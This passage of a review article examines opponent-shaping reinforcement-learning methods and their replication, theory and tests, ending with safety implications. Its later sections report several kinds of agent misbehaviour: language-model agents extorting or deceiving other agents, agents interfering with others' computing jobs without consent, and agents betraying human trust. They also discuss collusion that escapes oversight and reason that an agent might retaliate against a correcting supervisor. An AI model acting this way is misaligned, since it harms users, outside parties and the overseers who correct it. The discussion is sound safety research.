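They then ran a Coin Game league in which Advantage Alignment agents met LOQA, POLA and M-FOS agents, along with players that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and with the constant cooperator, and the constant defector could not exploit them. Since they did only about as well as the LOQA agents, the benefits of Advantage Alignment in this game were a simpler update and a short training time of 30 minutes.

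The result against the constant cooperator also shows that these agents do not always maximise their return against the player they meet. The best response to a player that never retaliates is to take every coin. Agents that train against copies and past versions of themselves learn that stealing leads to retaliation, and they still hold back from stealing when the other player never retaliates.

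The IPD results have been hard to reproduce. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to replicate both methods before including them in their tournaments. LOQA reached its published policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three runs with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, and Lee and colleagues left both methods out of the tournaments.

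Advantage Alignment's failure is harder to interpret. Its released code doesn't cover the IPD experiment and the paper doesn't give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method on LOQA's code and try two sets of payoffs. An undocumented detail could explain why their results differ from the paper's. LOQA's failure is more worrying because its code and payoffs are public. Learning tit-for-tat in the simplest test game seems to depend more on settings or chance than either original paper suggests.

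### How closely the methods are related

Duque and colleagues argue that earlier shaping methods already aligned advantages, and they give one theorem for LOLA and another for LOQA.

The LOQA theorem is the stronger of the two. It shows that LOQA's second term equals the Advantage Alignment term, except that LOQA multiplies each of the agent's earlier advantages by 1 − π̃²(bₖ | sₖ). Here π̃² is LOQA's estimate of how likely the opponent was to make the move it made. This factor comes from the sum that Advantage Alignment drops. It is close to zero when the opponent's move was almost certain, since the agent can hardly make such a move more likely.

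For LOLA, the theorem requires the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, taken over all actions and situations, to be orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to one another). No policy can satisfy this exactly, because the probabilities of the actions in any situation must add up to 1. Raising one lowers another, so the gradients cannot all be independent.

The LOLA term also pairs the advantages differently. It multiplies the agent's current and later advantages by the opponent's advantages from earlier rounds, whereas Advantage Alignment multiplies the agent's earlier advantages by the opponent's current one. The theorem supports calling the two updates similar, since both multiply the two players' advantages together, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

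### Whether Nash equilibria survive

A third theorem states that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. If the players are already at an equilibrium, the added term is supposed to be zero, so they stay there. This would be an improvement on LOLA and MeVa, which can both move players away from an equilibrium.

The method is also probably not as close to LOLA as Duque and colleagues suggest. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) examines a version of LOLA with an adjustable amount of shaping. That version is guaranteed to preserve fixed points only when the amount is infinitesimal.

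The proof starts from the correct premise that, at an equilibrium, all the actions the opponent uses are equally good for it, so each has an advantage of zero. But this advantage is averaged over the agent's possible actions, while the update uses the advantage for the particular pair of actions the two players took. Even when the opponent can't gain by switching between its own actions, it can still gain or lose from the agent's.

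The difference disappears in a pure equilibrium, where each player takes only one action in each situation. With nothing to average over, the advantages are zero and the theorem holds. The term is zero for any pair of deterministic policies, whether or not they form an equilibrium.

Mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, are different. The following example is an independent check, not taken from the paper or a published critique of it. Two players repeatedly play Chicken, using policies that can respond to the previous round. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets +1.

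If each player goes straight with probability 0.1, regardless of earlier moves, then swerving earns −0.1 on average, and going straight also earns −0.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). Neither player can gain by changing its policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The agent's advantage in the last round was its payoff minus the average payoff of −0.1, which gives +0.1 if both players swerved and −0.9 if the agent swerved and the opponent went straight. Advantages from earlier rounds average out to zero. In the current round, the opponent does 0.2 better than its average if the agent swerves and 1.8 worse if the agent goes straight.

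The added term therefore makes the agent swerve more often after mutual swerving, and go straight more often after the opponent has driven it off the road. The ordinary gradient is zero at this point, so it doesn't counteract either change. If the policy had no memory, the changes would cancel on average. With one round of memory, the agent can respond differently to each outcome, so the changes don't cancel. The agent then leaves the equilibrium, which means the theorem doesn't hold in general.

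Leaving an equilibrium is not necessarily a fault. In this example the agent moves towards reciprocity, answering restraint with restraint and aggression with aggression, which is what opponent shaping is meant to encourage. But if a designer wants players to stay at a mixed equilibrium, the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

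## Tests in larger settings, and what they mean for safety

The IPD and the Coin Game have two players and a fairly obvious way to cooperate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also reports two harder tests: a negotiation with a continuous range of bids and a seven-player game about a shared resource. Other researchers have since tried opponent shaping in a simulated economy and with language models.

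### Negotiation

In the negotiation game, two agents repeatedly divide several items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Each agent bids between 0 and 5 for every item. Its reward for an item is the item's value to it multiplied by its bid, then divided by the sum of the two bids or by 5, whichever is larger.

Suppose there are two items and each agent prefers a different one. If both agents bid 5 for their favourite and 1 for the other item, each earns 4.33. If both bid 5 for both items, each earns 3. If one agent bids 5 for both while the other bids 5 only for its favourite and 1 for the other item, the first earns 4.67 and the second earns 2.67. The payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although an agent gains little by bidding 5 for both items.

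Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate, so ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a player that always defects.

Duque and colleagues made the game easier than the original, in which agents know only their own values and exchange several offers. They made the values public because Advantage Alignment trains on the opponent's rewards and would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. The agents therefore never had to infer each other's values. Training was also unstable, apparently when bids clustered at the maximum, so they used the checkpoint with the best return instead of the final one. The method can evidently find a reciprocal policy in this game but doesn't reliably keep it as training continues.

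### A shared orchard

In Commons Harvest Open, seven agents pick apples from six bushes. A picked apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby, and it never grows back if none remain. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can zap other agents.

In the test, five copies of a trained agent played with two greedy outsiders. Scores measured what the five copies earned, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others gets 1. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, compared with 0.94 for the strongest baselines. Picking the best of ten follows the rules of an earlier contest, but the result is weak evidence of how a typical run would score. The agents had also trained in groups much like those in the test, with five current copies and two past versions.

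The most informative result concerns β, the weight on the shaping term.

| β | Typical behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eat apples as fast as possible | Greedy play |
| 1 | Guard a bush, zap intruders and pick with some restraint | Best score in the test |
| 2 | Move between bushes and leave some apples on each | Highest collective return, but greedy outsiders exploit it |

Putting more weight on the shaping term made agents more considerate, but the most considerate agents did poorly in the test. The best weight depends on which opponents the agents will meet, and a designer has to choose it before knowing this. The winning behaviour looks more like defending property than like tit-for-tat.

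Reciprocity is harder to direct in a group. Because the update adds up all the other players' advantages, it doesn't distinguish the player who caused a loss from the others. An agent can still learn to zap an intruder, presumably because that protects its own apples. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) restrict their method to two players, partly because it is then clear who defected and whom to punish.

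### Climate investment

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy under climate risk. Its five authors include Duque and Courville but not Cooijmans. In the standard version, five companies and three investors interact over 100 simulated years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts destroy capital, but they become less likely as the companies together spend more on reducing the risk.

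The original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Investors who cared almost only about environmental scores ended up with about the same wealth and mitigation as selfish ones. The researchers prove, for a simplified version, that whether there is a dilemma depends on how much a dollar of mitigation achieves. If it achieves very little, nobody should mitigate, and if it achieves a lot, a company gains by mitigating on its own. The dilemma arises in between, where mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it. The researchers therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective in the full simulation, and environmental incentives then began to affect the results.

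Advantage Alignment agents then produced more total wealth than any of the PPO agents. The PPO agents spent more on mitigation and ended with the same climate risk, so free-riding doesn't seem to have been their main problem. Advantage Alignment agents did better by spending when risk was rising and by sharing the cost, so the result is better evidence of coordination than of overcoming selfishness.

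PPO agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards found good policies with two companies and two investors but not with more, while Advantage Alignment still worked with ten agents in total. The researchers suspect that a shared total makes it hard to tell whose actions helped.

Their explanation for the success of Advantage Alignment nevertheless makes it sound more like shared reward. While agents are improving, they underestimate their future returns, so their advantages tend to be positive. The added term then favours actions that benefit the other players, much as shared reward would. This bias fades as their estimates catch up.

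In the Advantage Alignment runs, all the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another. The experiment therefore shows what a single designer can achieve by training every participant. Agents trained separately by rival firms might behave quite differently.

### Training language models to reciprocate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* finds that language models fall into the trap after further training, even though they have already learned human social norms. Its six authors include Aghajohari, Duque and Courville, but again not Cooijmans. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, with each model learning from its own reward, and all of the models ended up playing greedily.

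The games were the IPD with neutral labels for the moves, a text version of the negotiation game (Split No-Comm), and a new game called Trust-and-Split. In each round of Trust-and-Split, both agents privately receive a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values them at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both bid for the coins. They earn the most in total if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the winner. Agents trained in the ordinary way were honest about their hands, but each still claimed all the coins.

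The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, with Advantage Alignment. The table shows average returns per round, with the first-named agent's return first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
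| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents gained a good part of the benefits of cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, which they had not done in the Coin Game.

In another test, a Qwen model trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and used little reasoning. The smaller model learned to cheat, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. When the opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher reward. So an agent that reciprocates can protect itself against a newcomer trying to exploit it.

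The method is still fragile. In each of the two splitting games, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. With Olmo 3, another small model, all three runs ended in malformed text, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for it. If β is too large, an agent can exploit the added term by doing badly itself, since two negative advantages have a positive product that increases the term.

Training also requires access to the other agents' rewards, although the finished agent does not need it. Morri and colleagues avoid this requirement with an agent that predicts how the other player will respond to each of its moves, then uses its own Q-values, with the roles swapped, to estimate how the other player would fare. In their experiments, one such agent could lead ordinary learners to cooperate by switching between cooperation and defection. Swapping roles makes sense only if both players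 have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, a narrower case than the negotiation or investment games.

### The same influence used for exploitation

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi of University College London tested whether one language model can steer another's learning. Cooijmans was not involved. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the M-FOS approach to language models. A shaper plays five episodes of 20 rounds each against a naive learner, which updates itself after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, so it learns from how the other model has changed. Its prompt contains the last moves and a running count of earlier outcomes.

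Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. In the IPD, two naive learners got 1 a round each, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper got 3.96, and its opponent got 0.10. This goes further than MeVa's extortion, which left naive learners with roughly the payoff for mutual defection. During training the shaper cut back its cooperation, held it steady long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew the rest. One possible reason the opponent didn't recover is that it had almost stopped trying defection and so couldn't discover that defecting would earn it more.

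ShapeLLM also produced cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the stag but either can safely catch a hare alone, a shaper raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. In a modified IPD, the shaper got 5.88 and the learner 2.86, compared with 1 each for two naive learners. But mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome in both games. That is always true in the Stag Hunt, and Garcia Segura and colleagues had changed the shaper's payoffs to make it true in the modified IPD. In these experiments, the shaper led its partner to cooperate when cooperation gave the shaper the highest payoff, and left its partner badly off when it didn't.

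*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can be vulnerable to this even when its weights no longer change. The Google team trained small sequence models on a 100-round IPD, half the time against one another and half the time against random fixed policies. The models learned to identify their opponent and adapt during a game, without any change to their weights. A new agent trained against one of these frozen models learned to extort it.

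When two extortionists then trained against each other, both became more cooperative, as Meulemans and colleagues had found with explicit shaping. The full training mix also led to cooperation. Models that were told whom they faced, or that trained only against each other, ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation doesn't require special shaping methods, such as those in the Mila papers. The evidence so far comes from one simple game, but if the conclusion holds for large language models, which also adapt to what they read, both reciprocity and extortion could appear without anyone designing an agent to shape others.

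### The case for reciprocity between AI agents

The safety case for this research starts from agents that serve different people. The group may do badly even if each agent does what its own user wants. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) examined this in *Worse Together*, using recent models in 77 scenarios where agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They compared a single agent that served everybody with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

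The single agent did better in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

Appointing a lead agent often helped, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may not have one. Reciprocity is attractive because it needs no common owner or supervisor.

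Yet much of what went wrong in *Worse Together* was poor coordination, which reciprocity wouldn't fix. A user's request was nearly always sent to the agent finalising a group order or booking, but that agent often acted before receiving it. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' computing jobs without consent, but runs with such interference usually scored *higher* for the group. The study is good evidence that separate agents can make a group worse off, but it only weakly supports opponent shaping as the remedy.

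Reciprocity also requires agents to interact repeatedly and recognise each other. Two agents that meet once to arrange a restaurant booking can do neither. In large groups, keeping track of every partner takes a lot of effort, and rules or institutions may support cooperation better.

### Manipulation and collusion

The main objection to opponent shaping is that it doesn't ensure that the other learner benefits. Garcia Segura and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the same techniques can be used for exploitation. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that influences opponents' beliefs. The reward function determines whether the method moves those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion.

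Self-play results are reassuring mainly about agents of similar ability, since shapers often exploit naive learners. The weaker party could also be a person. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained agents against a network that imitated human choices, then found that the agents could steer real people. In a game of trust, an agent rewarded for its own profit built trust and then betrayed it, while an agent rewarded for fairness led people to more equal outcomes. The study shows that learned influence can carry over to people and that its effect depends on the agent's reward, although this was not opponent shaping in LOLA's sense.

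Collusion is a different danger, because it arises when reciprocity succeeds. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high and punish any cut, they solve their own dilemma at their customers' expense. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, including Duque and Gidel, proved in 2023 that simple learners can come to cooperate in the IPD, and they used the word "collude" in their paper's title. The mathematics is the same whether outsiders gain or lose, and agents have no reason to consider customers if their rewards leave them out.

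The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes a 2025 warning by Lewis Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could collude and develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It adds that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as being open to correction or easy to monitor. Such a group could be harder to break up if its agents are good at sustaining cooperation. None of the shaping experiments tested this, because none included an overseer for the agents to collude against.

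### Cooperation is not alignment with people

An agent can cooperate with other agents without being aligned with people, that is, without pursuing what its users and the public would want. All four Mila methods take each agent's reward as given. If that reward poorly measures what people want, better cooperation may only help the agents pursue the wrong goal together.

Anthropic has evidence that cooperation among agents does not ensure ethical behavior. Its researchers simulated a consultancy and a software team, each made up of language-model agents with different roles and a common goal. The groups found more effective solutions than a single agent did, but less ethical ones. These agents had no dilemma to solve among themselves, so teaching them to reciprocate would not have addressed the ethical problem.

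Reciprocity could conflict with human control. After an agent has done badly, the Advantage Alignment term favours actions that harm the other player. This is useful against a partner who steals coins, but if the other player were a human supervisor whose corrections lowered the agent's reward, the term would favour retaliation against the supervisor. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment, but it suggests that a designer should keep supervisors out of the set of players with whom an agent learns to reciprocate.
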